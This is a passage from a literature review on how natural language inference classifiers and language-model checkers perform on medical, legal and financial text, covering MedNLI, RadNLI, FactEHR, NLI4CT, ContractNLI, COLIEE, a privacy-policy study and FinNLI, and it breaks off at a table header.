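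Nam and colleagues also report an accuracy of 90.6%, well above anything in the table. One of their methods considers the three hypotheses for a premise together and gives each a different label, which probably explains much of the difference. That method works only because MedNLI has exactly one hypothesis of each kind per premise, so it wouldn't suit checking reasoning steps, where there is no guarantee that one step in three is valid.

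### Shortcuts in hypotheses written by physicians

MedNLI's hypotheses contain patterns that help predict their labels, even though people with medical training wrote them. Herlihy and Rudinger trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, almost twice the 33.3% expected from guessing. It correctly identified 73% of contradictions, compared with 61% of neutral hypotheses and 54% of entailments.

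The researchers identified three habits behind these results. To write an entailment, physicians often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in an altered mental state. For a contradiction, they often wrote that everything was fine. Of the pairs that fitted this last pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The records come from intensive care, where a hypothesis about normal heart rhythm or blood sugar is usually false.

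These are medical versions of the patterns that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. Expertise helped the physicians write medically accurate sentences, but like SNLI's crowd workers, they had to invent three sentences per premise, one for each label, after reading an example of each. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that the examples may reinforce these patterns and that busy experts have good reason to write correct but trivial inferences. Unlike in SNLI, the length of a hypothesis gave no useful clue to its label.

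Herlihy and Rudinger also used an algorithm to separate the pairs that simple classifiers could label easily from the difficult ones. On the difficult test pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy fell to 40%, close to the 37% from always choosing the most common label. Scores on the difficult pairs therefore measure medical inference better than scores on the full MedNLI test set.

### From patient notes to radiology reports

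The tendency to treat normal findings as contradictions could be especially harmful in radiology, where many reports describe nothing abnormal. For *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) needed an inference classifier for chest X-ray reports and found that one trained on MedNLI did not work well. They wrote rules that automatically selected and labelled sentence pairs from existing reports.

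The rules use software that finds the body parts and observations in each sentence and detects negation. Another program measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. The examples below are shortened.

| Label | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar sentences, both negated or both not, with no new finding in the hypothesis | The heart is mildly enlarged | The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged |
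| Neutral | Similar sentences, but the hypothesis adds a finding | No edema or consolidation | No consolidation, effusion or edema |
| Neutral | Same findings with opposite modifiers | A small left effusion is new | A small right effusion has worsened |
| Neutral | Different findings of the same type | Minimal lower lobe atelectasis | The cardiac silhouette is enlarged |
| Neutral | Same findings, but a different status word | Normal silhouette | The silhouette is unchanged |
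| Contradiction | Matching findings, with one sentence negated | Small bilateral effusions | No effusions |

The entailment and contradiction rules each produced 2,000 pairs, and the four neutral rules produced 500 each, for a total of 6,000. Some of the labels are doubtful. In the first row, mild enlargement does not establish mild-to-moderate enlargement, and "again" refers to an earlier scan that the premise doesn't mention.

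For validation and testing, a medical expert and a language-technology expert labelled 480 pairs of report sentences in both directions. Half of the resulting 960 pairs became the test set, called RadNLI. The classifier was a BERT network, and the scores are averages of five runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on RadNLI | Accuracy on MedNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| MedNLI and 6,000 radiology pairs | 77.8% | 79.8% |

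Training on the automatically labelled pairs raised accuracy on radiology by 24.5 points and lowered it on MedNLI by 1.1 points, a drop within the margin of error. The experts labelled only the validation and test pairs.

Unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain the MedNLI-trained classifier's score of 53.3%, because Miura and colleagues had further pretrained BERT on MIMIC-III's radiology reports, without inference labels, before either kind of training. The rules probably taught it how to compare two findings. For example, a left effusion and a right effusion do not contradict each other, because a patient can have fluid around both lungs. SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe one event could encourage a classifier to label them a contradiction. Similarly, "unchanged" does not mean "normal", since an abnormality can remain unchanged.

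A MedNLI classifier may perform better on ordinary radiology sentences than the low score suggests. Miura and colleagues used an existing MedNLI classifier to choose equal numbers of predicted entailments, neutral pairs and contradictions for the test set, because most randomly chosen pairs would be neutral. But if true entailments and contradictions are rare, many of the pairs the classifier labeled that way will be mistakes, which a similar classifier is likely to repeat.

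Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat "clinical" text as a single domain. MedNLI and RadNLI draw on records from the same hospital, yet a classifier trained on one scored almost 28 points lower on the other. MedNLI pairs a line from a patient's history with a sentence a clinician wrote to fit a label, while RadNLI pairs two sentences from radiologists' reports. Romanov and Shivade's tests of word vectors are further evidence of differences within medicine. Vectors trained on hospital notes raised MedNLI accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points, while vectors trained on almost three times as much text from biomedical abstracts raised it by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

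Miura and colleagues then applied the improved classifier to machine-written text. They trained a system to write reports from X-ray images, rewarding it when its findings matched those in the radiologist's report. In one version, the classifier also compared each generated sentence with the most similar sentence in the radiologist's report, and findings in contradictory sentences usually earned no reward. Adding the classifier raised the precision of the generated findings from 46.3% to 50.3% but lowered their recall from 73.2% to 65.1%, so F1 stayed at 56.7.

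The reward's rank correlation with clinical accuracy was 0.255 with the classifier and 0.196 without it. The classifier added some information, but even the higher correlation is too weak to judge individual reports. The system trained with the classifier still overstated some findings. For example, when a radiologist wrote that mild edema "cannot be excluded", the system reported that edema was present.

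### Facts that language models extracted from notes

*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of machine-written clinical statements. It used GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B to break 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into short statements of fact. The notes were progress notes, nursing notes, discharge summaries and procedure notes, which include radiology reports. Pairing the facts with the notes produced 987,266 premise-hypothesis pairs. Clinical experts labelled 3,504 of these pairs as entailed or not entailed, with 2,468 used for development and 1,036 for the final evaluation.

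Fact precision is the share of extracted facts that the note entails. Suppose a note reads "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air there. A model might extract four facts:

| Extracted fact | Entailed by the note? |
|---|---|
| There is a pleural effusion on the left side. | Yes |
| The effusion is larger than on the previous scan. | Yes |
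| There is no pneumothorax. | Yes |
| A CT scan shows the effusion. | No, because the note does not name the type of scan |

Fact precision is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Fact recall is the share of the note's sentences that the list of facts entails. Here it is 2 out of 2, but it would have been 1 out of 2 if the model had left out the third fact.

Precision also depends on how finely a model divides the text. If the model merged the first two facts into one sentence, precision would fall to 2 out of 3 without any change in content. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence of the note, while Llama 3 8B produced only 0.60. Such differences make scores for different models hard to compare, even with a perfect checker.

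To choose a checker, Munnangi and colleagues tested five prompted language models on four existing datasets and their own development set. Each model labelled each pair only as entailed or not entailed, so the scores aren't comparable with the three-label accuracies for MedNLI. The table gives F1 on entailed pairs, in percent. The last row is calculated from the share of entailed pairs, which is inferred from the reported scores.

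| Checker | SNLI | MultiNLI | SciTail | MedNLI | FactEHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.9 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.4 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.0 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 74.5 | 58.8 |
| Accept everything | 51 | 52 | 57 | 50 | 83 |

The four stronger models score highest on FactEHR, but about 71% of its development pairs are entailed, compared with a third of MedNLI's. Balanced accuracy corrects for this difference. Calculated from GPT-4o's reported scores, it is lowest on FactEHR, at about 86%, compared with about 87% on MedNLI, 89% on SciTail, 90% on MultiNLI and 92% on SNLI.

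GPT-4o also made opposite mistakes on the two clinical datasets. On MedNLI, it rejected 24% of the entailed hypotheses and accepted about 2% of the others. On FactEHR, it rejected 4% of the entailed statements and accepted about 24% of the others. Different labeling rules may explain much of this. In MedNLI, a hypothesis could be labeled true based on medical knowledge, whereas FactEHR's annotators had to reject any statement that included information missing from the text.

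Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o to label all 987,266 pairs and describe it as a reasonable proxy for human judgement. On the 1,036 evaluation pairs, it accepted 96.1% of the entailed statements but rejected only 64.7% of the unsupported ones, which a checker is meant to find. Its overall accuracy was still 86.7% because about 70% of the pairs are entailed.

This leniency may have inflated the fact-precision scores. GPT-4o's labels put Llama 3 8B's precision at about 84% on procedure and nursing notes. When experts reviewed facts from 20 notes, they judged 45% of Llama's to be correct, compared with 96% of Gemini's and all of GPT-4o's. The gap between Llama's two scores does not directly measure GPT-4o's error, because the samples differ and the reviewers' written guidelines were unclear.

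FactEHR would have been a good test for an inference classifier, but the paper reports only that earlier models "such as RoBERTa" consistently performed worse than models like GPT-4o. It gives no scores, training data or thresholds. Input length could explain some of the difference. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at once, and the discharge summaries average 2,253. Unless the researchers split the notes, RoBERTa would have processed less than a quarter of a typical summary, and could have rejected facts from the rest because its input did not support them.

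### Clinical trial reports

Clinical trial reports are more formal than hospital notes, but checking claims about them often requires arithmetic or specialist definitions. NLI4CT pairs sections of breast cancer trial reports with statements about them, and its only labels are entailment and contradiction. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) explains that some items treat missing evidence as evidence of absence. In one example, the statement says that a trial has two cohorts, and the report describes a single daily dose. The label is contradiction because the report mentions no second cohort, though an SNLI annotator could reasonably choose neutral.

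Other items depend on assumptions that neither text states. In one trial, the first cohort receives 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and the second receives 0.01 mg. The statement that everyone in the first cohort receives a higher dose than anyone in the second counts as entailed, because a 40 kg patient in the first cohort would receive 1.6 mg and a 150 kg patient in the second only 1.5 mg. The proof assumes that every patient weighs between 40 and 150 kg.

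The 2024 version of the task also tested how systems responded to edits, using 500 original test statements and 5,000 altered ones. Consistency measures how often a system keeps its answer when an edit preserves the meaning, and faithfulness measures how often it changes a correct answer when an edit reverses the label. Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, fine-tuned the open model Mixtral on reasoning written by GPT-4 and compared it with a version trained to give only a label. Both versions had an F1 of 78.7 on the original statements. Writing out the reasoning raised faithfulness from 81.0% to 89.7% but slightly lowered consistency, from 73.6% to 72.2%.

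The reasoning version often rejected statements that included a true but irrelevant definition, such as an explanation of a rare bladder tumour added to a claim about a breast cancer trial. Its consistency on these edits was 57.8%, compared with 65.5% for the label-only version. But the report does not contain the definition, so a strict inference classifier would also be right not to label the longer statement as entailed. NLI4CT treats the addition as harmless, while FactEHR's guidelines would require annotators to reject the longer statement.

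Fine-tuning also helped smaller models. Jullien and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on 500 examples of correct reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. For most prompts, macro-F1 rose by 8 to 12 points. The best small model, Phi-4, reached 72.9, compared with 80 for GPT-4o-mini. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 64.3 when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

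The gains partly carried over to other clinical tasks. After training on NLI4CT alone, the small models improved in 24 of 32 comparisons on MedNLI and a task that involves matching patients to trials. The largest gain was 20 points, and no loss exceeded 3 points. This is more encouraging than the radiology result, but the researchers reduced both tasks to two labels. Fine-tuning also taught the models to answer in the required format, which could account for some of the gain.

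### Medical knowledge and generated reasoning

A checker might fail on medical text because it lacks the facts or because it applies them badly. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate these causes. They wrote ten inference items for each of four kinds of clinical reasoning and matched each item with direct questions about the knowledge it required. One item pairs a description of a patient with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, with the statement that the treatment should improve blood sugar, reduce cardiovascular risk and protect the kidneys. The matching question asks whether the dose is unsafe for this patient.

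Jullien and colleagues report that six language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the knowledge questions and 25% on the inference items, although the inference scores in their results table average 21%. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it reliably.

Their labels allow another explanation. The metformin pair is labeled a contradiction, but an unsafe drug can still lower blood sugar, so "neutral" is also defensible under SNLI's definitions. Another item pairs the statement that 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with the claim that the drug speeds up healing. Without a comparison group, that claim is unproven rather than false. The template for such items labels them as contradictions, but the paper's discussion describes "neutral" as correct.

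The scores also suggest a disagreement over labels. Random guessing among three labels would give about 33%, but o3 scored 0% on two of the four tasks while answering 86% to 100% of the matching knowledge questions correctly. A model that couldn't reason would probably be right occasionally, so a score of zero is more likely if the model consistently applies a different standard or makes the same mistake.

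In one type of item, the statement names a common minor side effect as a trial's greatest risk even though a rarer one is far more dangerous. Models averaged only 9% on the task that includes these items. But the study is weak evidence about the limits of current models, because it used ten items per task and tested models from 2025 or earlier.

None of these studies tests an inference classifier on the steps of a generated clinical argument, and a limited search found no study that does. Liu and Thoma came closest when they ran a classifier trained on MultiNLI over GPT-4's reasoning about clinical trials, but they used it, together with keyword matching, only to identify GPT-4's final verdict. They kept the reasoning whenever that verdict was correct, so faulty steps could remain in their training data.

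Recent work on machine-generated medical reasoning uses checkers other than inference classifiers. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests prompted language models and process reward models, which score each step of an answer. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that searches for medical evidence and writes a critique before judging a whole chain of steps.

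The labels in this work would need changes to suit an inference classifier. In MedPRMBench, a valid step must be both medically correct and logically sound. The clinical prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) also requires a step to be clinically appropriate and supported by the patient's case. A step can fail these tests even if it follows from the steps before it. REVEAL avoids this problem by labelling facts and logic separately.

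*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) has more than 10,000 reasoning steps with GPT-generated labels, and graduate students checked labels against medical references. One incorrect step states that blood flow in leg veins is triphasic, a pattern typical of arteries. If the patient's case and the earlier steps don't mention the pattern, an inference classifier should label both this claim and the correct claim about arteries as neutral. It could not tell them apart without a medical reference as its premise.

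## Contracts, statutes and privacy policies

Lawyers write more explicitly than doctors do, but they often split one rule across several places. A contract may define a word on its first page, use it on the fourth and add an exception on the ninth. A clearly worded sentence can therefore be a misleading premise on its own. The short premises in SNLI and MultiNLI give a classifier little training in combining parts of a rule that appear far apart.

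### Where legal and everyday readings differ

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) covers non-disclosure agreements, which oblige whoever receives confidential information to protect it. In one example, the recipient promises to "permit access to the Confidential Information only to its Representatives", and the hypothesis is that the recipient may share some of the information with third parties such as consultants. The clause entails the hypothesis if the contract defines "Representatives" to include professional advisers and anyone else who works with the company. In everyday English, however, a company's representatives are its own people and "only" excludes outsiders, so the hypothesis looks neutral or even contradictory.

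Exceptions can reverse a sentence's meaning in the same way. A ban on disclosure "to any person or entity, except its employees or partners" allows disclosure to employees, although the first half of the sentence forbids it. The exception may also be pages away from the ban.

Under SNLI's rules, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open is neutral, but in law an omission can settle the question. Article 126 of Japan's Civil Code gives a person five years to cancel certain acts, counted from when the person becomes able to confirm the act, with an outer limit of 20 years from the act itself. A bar exam question includes the statement that the five years run from the act. The article never expressly rules this out, but lawyers treat its list of time limits as complete, so the statement is false. A classifier could wrongly label it neutral, or label it entailed because the two texts share almost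 all their words.

### ContractNLI and its baselines

ContractNLI pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses. Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses, and a computational linguistics researcher decided the labels with help from two crowd workers. For each entailment or contradiction, the annotators also marked evidence spans, the sentences or list items that justify the label. The contracts average 2,254 tokens, and 86% exceed BERT's 512-token limit. Koreeda and Manning therefore built a model that splits each contract into overlapping sections, estimates which spans are evidence, and gives more weight to sections that seem to contain evidence.

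The table shows results, in percent, on whole contracts with all three labels, averaged over the hypotheses. Every system except the first was trained on 423 labelled contracts.

| System | Accuracy | F1, contradiction | F1, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 67.4 | 8.3 | 42.8 |
| Simple classifier based on word counts | 73.3 | 19.7 | 64.1 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 28.7 | 76.5 |
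| BERT-large | 87.5 | 35.7 | 83.4 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 88.5 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge, first trained to find contract clauses | 89.2 | 40.5 | 85.9 |

Accuracy was high, but even the best model did poorly on contradictions, which Koreeda and Manning attribute to their rarity. Extra pretraining on legal text gave mixed results. Pretraining on non-disclosure agreements raised BERT-base's accuracy to 86.4% but did not improve BERT-large's, and a BERT-base model adapted to case law and contracts scored only 79.4%. On research papers, by contrast, SciBERT did much better than plain BERT because of its specialised pretraining.

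These scores are a poor guide to how well the models would check reasoning steps, because the 17 hypotheses are fixed. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with a meaningless symbol, BERT-large's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%, and BERT-base's from 83.8% to 83.0%. The models had mostly learned how to label contracts for each hypothesis, and could do so almost as well without its wording. A language model's reasoning steps have new conclusions each time, so a checker could not rely on having seen them in training.

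### Errors on exceptions

Koreeda and Manning examined how exceptions affected their best BERT-large model on the 61 development contracts. They excluded neutral pairs and calculated accuracy separately for the more common and less common of the two remaining labels.

| Exception that reverses the general rule | Accuracy, common label | Accuracy, rarer label |
|---|---|---|
| None in the same span | 91% | 77% |
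| In the same span | 92% | 40% |
| None in another span | 98% | 72% |
| In another span | 90% | 0% |

The model handled exceptions well when the answer was the usual one and badly when it was not. This suggests that its answers reflected what such contracts normally provide and not what the exception changed. The zero is weak evidence, however, because the percentages in the paper imply at most about four pairs with the rarer label and an exception in another span, and about nine with an exception in the same span.

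Koreeda and Manning also report 93% accuracy on pairs with references to definitions, and conclude that these references did not make pairs harder. But every such pair had the more common label, so a model that ignored the definition and always chose that label would have done just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could use definitions.

Some of the difficulty is in finding the relevant text. When the researchers gave the models the correct evidence and removed neutral pairs, F1 on contradictions rose from 49.0 to 65.7 for BERT-base and from 49.2 to 62.0 for BERT-large. F1 on entailments changed by about two points or less.

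### SENTLI with and without contract training

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested an off-the-shelf classifier on contracts, which Koreeda and Manning had not done. Their model in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* was SENTLI, a T5 model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC. The easier test used only the correct evidence as the premise and excluded neutral pairs. The harder test used whole contracts and all three labels.

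For a whole contract, SENTLI scores each sentence separately against the hypothesis. If the highest entailment or contradiction score exceeds 0.5, SENTLI assigns that label, and otherwise it assigns neutral. An optional second pass joins the highest-scoring sentences for each label into one premise and runs the classifier again. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction, in percent.

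| Training data | Correct evidence, no neutral pairs | Whole contracts, three labels | Whole contracts, best second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI only | 74.9 | 40.6 | – |
| SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI | 74.2 | 42.0 | – |
| All five datasets (SENTLI) | 78.2 | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| All five and ContractNLI | 89.5 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| ContractNLI only | 89.3 | 60.1 | – |
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 44.2 | 25.6 | – |

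When given the right passage, a classifier trained only on MultiNLI did far better than always guessing the most common label, so crowdsourced training carries over to contract language to a considerable degree. Schuster and colleagues stress that SENTLI also beat Koreeda and Manning's trained models in this test, but those models used the older BERT, so comparing the versions of T5 is more informative. Adding ContractNLI to the training data raised the average by 11 points, with a larger gain on contradictions (66.1 to 81.3) than on entailments (90.4 to 97.8). Once the model was trained on contract labels, the five general datasets barely improved its results.

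The first column overstates how useful SENTLI would be as a checker, because someone had already found the evidence and, without neutral pairs, the classifier never had to recognise that a contract leaves a question open. On whole contracts, its score was almost half as high. The whole-contract test changed both conditions at once, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from having to search the contract and how much from adding neutral pairs.

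The second pass recovered 11 points without any contract training, probably because it can bring a rule and its exception into the same premise. It made little difference to the version trained on ContractNLI. Without the second pass, that version led SENTLI by 22 points on whole contracts, close to the accuracy gain that radiology training brought on RadNLI. Part of the lead may come from training on the same 17 hypotheses used in the test, which an off-the-shelf classifier had not been trained on.

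### Japanese bar exam questions

COLIEE, an annual competition on legal retrieval and entailment, tests systems on new hypotheses every year. In its statute task, a system receives one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the bar exam. It answers "yes" if the articles entail the statement and "no" if they entail that it is false, with no neutral label. *Summary of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2023) reports the results on 101 questions. The organisers excluded GPT-4's results from the official ranking because they could not ensure that others would be able to reproduce them.

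| System | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca-XXL, prompted | 79 | 78.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted (unranked) | 76 to 79 | 75.2% to 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned Japanese model combined with rules | 70 | 69.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 67 | 66.3% |
| Always "no" | 52 | 51.5% |
| Multilingual BERT, weakest run | 49 | 48.5% |

A University of Alberta team came third of the eight ranked teams with the DeBERTa-large model. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) describes the model as trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and cites its score of 66.34% as evidence that such classifiers get worse on legal text. But the team had also fine-tuned it on earlier COLIEE questions, relabelling "yes" answers as entailment and "no" answers as contradiction. The score therefore reflects in-domain training, and the model might well have scored lower without it.

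The model answered 78% of the "yes" questions correctly but only 56% of the "no" questions, so as a checker it would have accepted 23 of the 52 false statements. The team attributed 14 of the model's 34 errors to confusion over who or what a word refers to. In one question, A sells a painting to C while B keeps it, and the relevant article mentions only a principal, an agent and a third party. The classifier has to match the letters to the roles before it can apply the rule. Generated legal arguments require the same matching whenever they apply a general rule to named people.

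Pretraining on legal text was not enough for a model to do well. In follow-up tests by the same team, four versions of Legal-BERT, pretrained on American and European legal texts, scored between 50% and 58%. Five small general models already trained on inference data scored between 60% and 65%, and a vote among them reached 70%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, and because the test had 101 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 9 points.

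Scores also depended on the prompts. The language model Flan-T5-XXL scored 75.2% with one team's prompts and 65.3% with another's. Rankings changed with the exam year too. On an older set of 111 questions, the winning system scored 64.9%, while the Japanese model with rules scored 69.4%.

Later language models did better on the 2023 questions, but not reliably on new ones. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) reports 82.2% on the 2023 questions and 86.2% on those from 2024 with a few worked examples in the prompt. In the 2025 competition, all three of the team's runs scored 74.0% and shared sixth place. The models may have seen the earlier questions in training, since those had been public for some time, or the 2025 exam may have been harder.

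### Contradictions in privacy policies

Brackin's own study is a more recent test of a classifier trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. The task is to find promises in a company's privacy policy that other parts of the same policy undermine. The study used 123 policies collected in 2026 and 115 from 2015. Three language models first rewrote the policies as short statements and sorted these into commitments and practices. The sentence pairs are therefore machine-written, but they paraphrase a human document and are not steps in an argument.

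After some filtering, an off-the-shelf DeBERTa classifier scored each commitment against practices from the same policy. Pairs that had a contradiction score of at least 0.5 and were similar enough in meaning went to a panel of three language models, where two votes confirmed a contradiction.

| Stage | 2026 policies | 2015 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs scored by the classifier | 3,965 | 9,877 |
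| Marked as contradictions by the classifier | 704 | 1,781 |
| Judged by the panel | 293 | 663 |
| Confirmed by the panel | 32 (10.9%) | 79 (11.9%) |

The 293 pairs include 30 left over from an earlier run. Without them, the panel confirmed 9.5%.

The classifier gave contradiction scores above 0.95 to 562 pairs that all three judges on the panel rejected, out of the 956 they saw. In one pair, which scored 0.9997, Roblox promises not to share video data and elsewhere describes giving usernames and email addresses to event hosts, but the statements concern different data. In another, American Airlines promises to keep personal information only as long as necessary and describes shredding paper documents. SNLI's single-scene assumption may contribute to such errors, as it may have done on RadNLI.

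No legal experts checked the panel's verdicts, however, so its low confirmation rate does not measure the classifier's precision. In an earlier pilot that compared whole passages, a single human reviewer judged 45 of 71 pairs marked by the classifier to be genuine contradictions and another 19 borderline. The panel dismissed 57 of the 71. If the reviewer was right, the panel was much too strict. Brackin acknowledges this problem and discloses a commercial interest in technology for analysing privacy policies.

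The classifier also appears to have missed many contradictions in the pilot. Of the 126 pairs the panel confirmed, 112 had scored below the classifier's threshold, many of them exactly zero. Long passages may explain some of these misses. Others may have arisen because the panel looked for practices that make a promise misleading, even if both statements could be literally true. Under SNLI's rules, a promise not to sell personal information and a disclosure of identifiers to advertising partners would be neutral if no money changes hands. In a 2022 case against the retailer Sephora, however, California's attorney general treated the exchange of customer data for advertising services as a sale, and on that reading the two statements can contradict each other.

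Splitting a policy into statements can also make an exception look like a contradiction. Kaleida Health, a hospital group, promises to obtain written authorisation before sharing health information, but its policy also allows some disclosures in a patient directory without that authorisation. US health privacy law requires providers to list such exceptions. A lawyer could read the two passages as a rule and its exception, but both the classifier and the panel labelled them a contradiction.

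Brackin repeated the study in August 2026 with different judges and newer versions of the models that extract statements. This time the panel judged every pair the classifier marked, and it confirmed 56 of 834 (about 7%) from the 2026 policies and 155 of 1,177 (about 13%) from the 2015 policies. These rates are again low, so the earlier result is less likely to have been peculiar to the first panel. But both panels consisted of language models, and their agreement does not establish that either is right.

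### Checking generated legal reasoning

People wrote the contracts, statutes and exam statements in these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning steps written by language models. There appears to be no published test of an inference classifier on labelled steps of generated legal reasoning, although suitable labels exist. The checkers researchers have tried on this kind of reasoning are language models.

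*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used questions on US civil procedure that come with the relevant rules. Human evaluators checked 120 answers by four language models for errors, about 537 steps in total. They labelled a premise as faulty if it misinterpreted the rules or the case, was irrelevant, or invented a fact. They also recorded whether each conclusion was right or wrong and whether it rested on false or incomplete premises.

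In one of the paper's examples, Marla is in Denver for a two-year programme and has no clear plans for afterwards. Her domicile, or legal home, is Denver, because the legal test is whether she intends to stay indefinitely, and having no definite plans to leave counts as that intention. Many language models conclude that her domicile is still Montana because the programme will end. An inference classifier could judge this step fairly only if its premise included the legal test as well as the facts about Marla.

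Mishra and colleagues built their checker from a set of GPT-4o prompts. It detected 83.9% to 90.6% of the faulty premises and passed 86.2% to 93.9% of the sound ones, depending on which model had written the answers. These rates may overstate the checker's accuracy, because the researchers had developed their error categories on the same 120 answers. The checker was worse at naming the type of error and often confused misinterpretations with irrelevant or invented premises.

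GPT-4o was also poor at judging whether premises were sufficient for a conclusion, as it had been on EntailmentBank, where a DeBERTa classifier did much better. A classifier might therefore help with this part of the task, if the relevant rules fit into its input. It would be less suited to other error labels. For example, it should accept an irrelevant premise if that premise is true and follows from the text.

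Other recent systems also use language models as checkers. *LegalReasoner* (2025) fine-tunes one on automatically generated labels to score each step of a legal judgment. The labels combine the step's correctness with whether it advances the argument. *LexReward* (2026) prompts a model to check whether the source text supports each inference, whether the steps are in a logical order and whether any essential step is missing.

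The largest set of step labels covers human reasoning. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) provides 59,771 labels for steps in 1,389 official legal decisions. The labels describe the reasoning in each decision but don't mark which steps are invalid, so testing a checker would require faulty steps from another source.

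## Financial filings and machine-written training pairs

Specialist inference data is scarce because experts' time is expensive. Researchers used rules to label the training pairs for radiology reports, and GPT-4 to label those for school-science proofs. A language model can also write new hypotheses with a requested label, which could make training data cheap for almost any subject. In *FinNLI*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) tried this in finance, which had no inference dataset of its own.

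### How language models wrote FinNLI

The premises are real sentences from companies' annual reports, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For each premise, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B wrote one entailment, one neutral hypothesis and one contradiction. The prompt included a random role for the model, such as compliance officer, and a random style, such as news or social media, to vary the wording. It also included instructions to write hypotheses that require arithmetic, dates or financial knowledge.

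The prompt included worked examples, and at least one of those printed in the paper has the wrong label. The premise in that example gives management fees of $535,000 for 2014 and $606,000 for 2013. The hypothesis that fees were lower in 2014 follows from the premise, but it is labeled a contradiction.

A filter then removed pairs whose superficial features, such as single words or the overlap between the two sentences, predicted the label too well. This weakened the shortcuts but did not eliminate them. For example, the statistic linking "might" to the neutral label fell from 57 to 26. The same association can produce wrong labels. In one pair, the premise states that an interruption in the supply of raw materials "could" harm a company's results, and the hypothesis repeats this with "might". The language model labelled the pair neutral, and the experts changed the label to entailment.

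| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Author of the hypotheses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development | 18,000 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Test | 3,304 | GPT-4 (2,057) and Llama 3.1 70B (1,247) | Finance professionals |

Each test pair has the majority label from three annotators with finance backgrounds. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88, far higher than on REVEAL or SciHal. The annotators worked in four rounds, and the researchers revised the prompts in response to their comments. The share of generated labels that the annotators confirmed rose from 65% to 76% for GPT-4 and from 65% to 77% for Llama.

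Llama also generated the training data from its final prompt, so a substantial share of the training labels must be wrong. The share is probably below 23%, because the test sample contains an unusual number of difficult pairs. In about half of them, an existing inference classifier had disagreed with the generated label. The experts overturned 47% of the labels in those cases, compared with 14% where the classifier had agreed.

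The two language models also made different mistakes. The researchers sampled the three labels evenly, but the experts labelled 953 of GPT-4's pairs as entailment and only 490 as neutral. This suggests that GPT-4 often labelled a hypothesis neutral when it followed from the premise. Llama's pairs included slightly more neutral pairs (505) than entailments (408). Both models' entailments often added a detail that was not in the premise. In one pair, a company says that it has identified priorities for growth in 2007, and the supposed entailment adds that the plan may involve restructuring parts of the business.

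### Classifiers and language models on FinNLI

Magomere and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf classifiers, a BART model trained on MultiNLI and a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. BART's accuracy fell from 89.9% on MultiNLI to 70.94% on FinNLI, and DeBERTa's fell from 91.1% to 68.31%.

The choice of test pairs exaggerates these 19- and 23-point losses. The classifier that helped select the pairs was also trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so BART and DeBERTa probably share many of its mistakes. It agreed with about 80% of the generated labels before the selection, but only about half in the test set. The selection of RadNLI's test pairs had a similar bias.

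The next table gives macro-F1 by type of document, in percent. FiLM is a version of RoBERTa-base with further pretraining on financial text.

| Classifier | Annual reports | SEC filings | Earnings calls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
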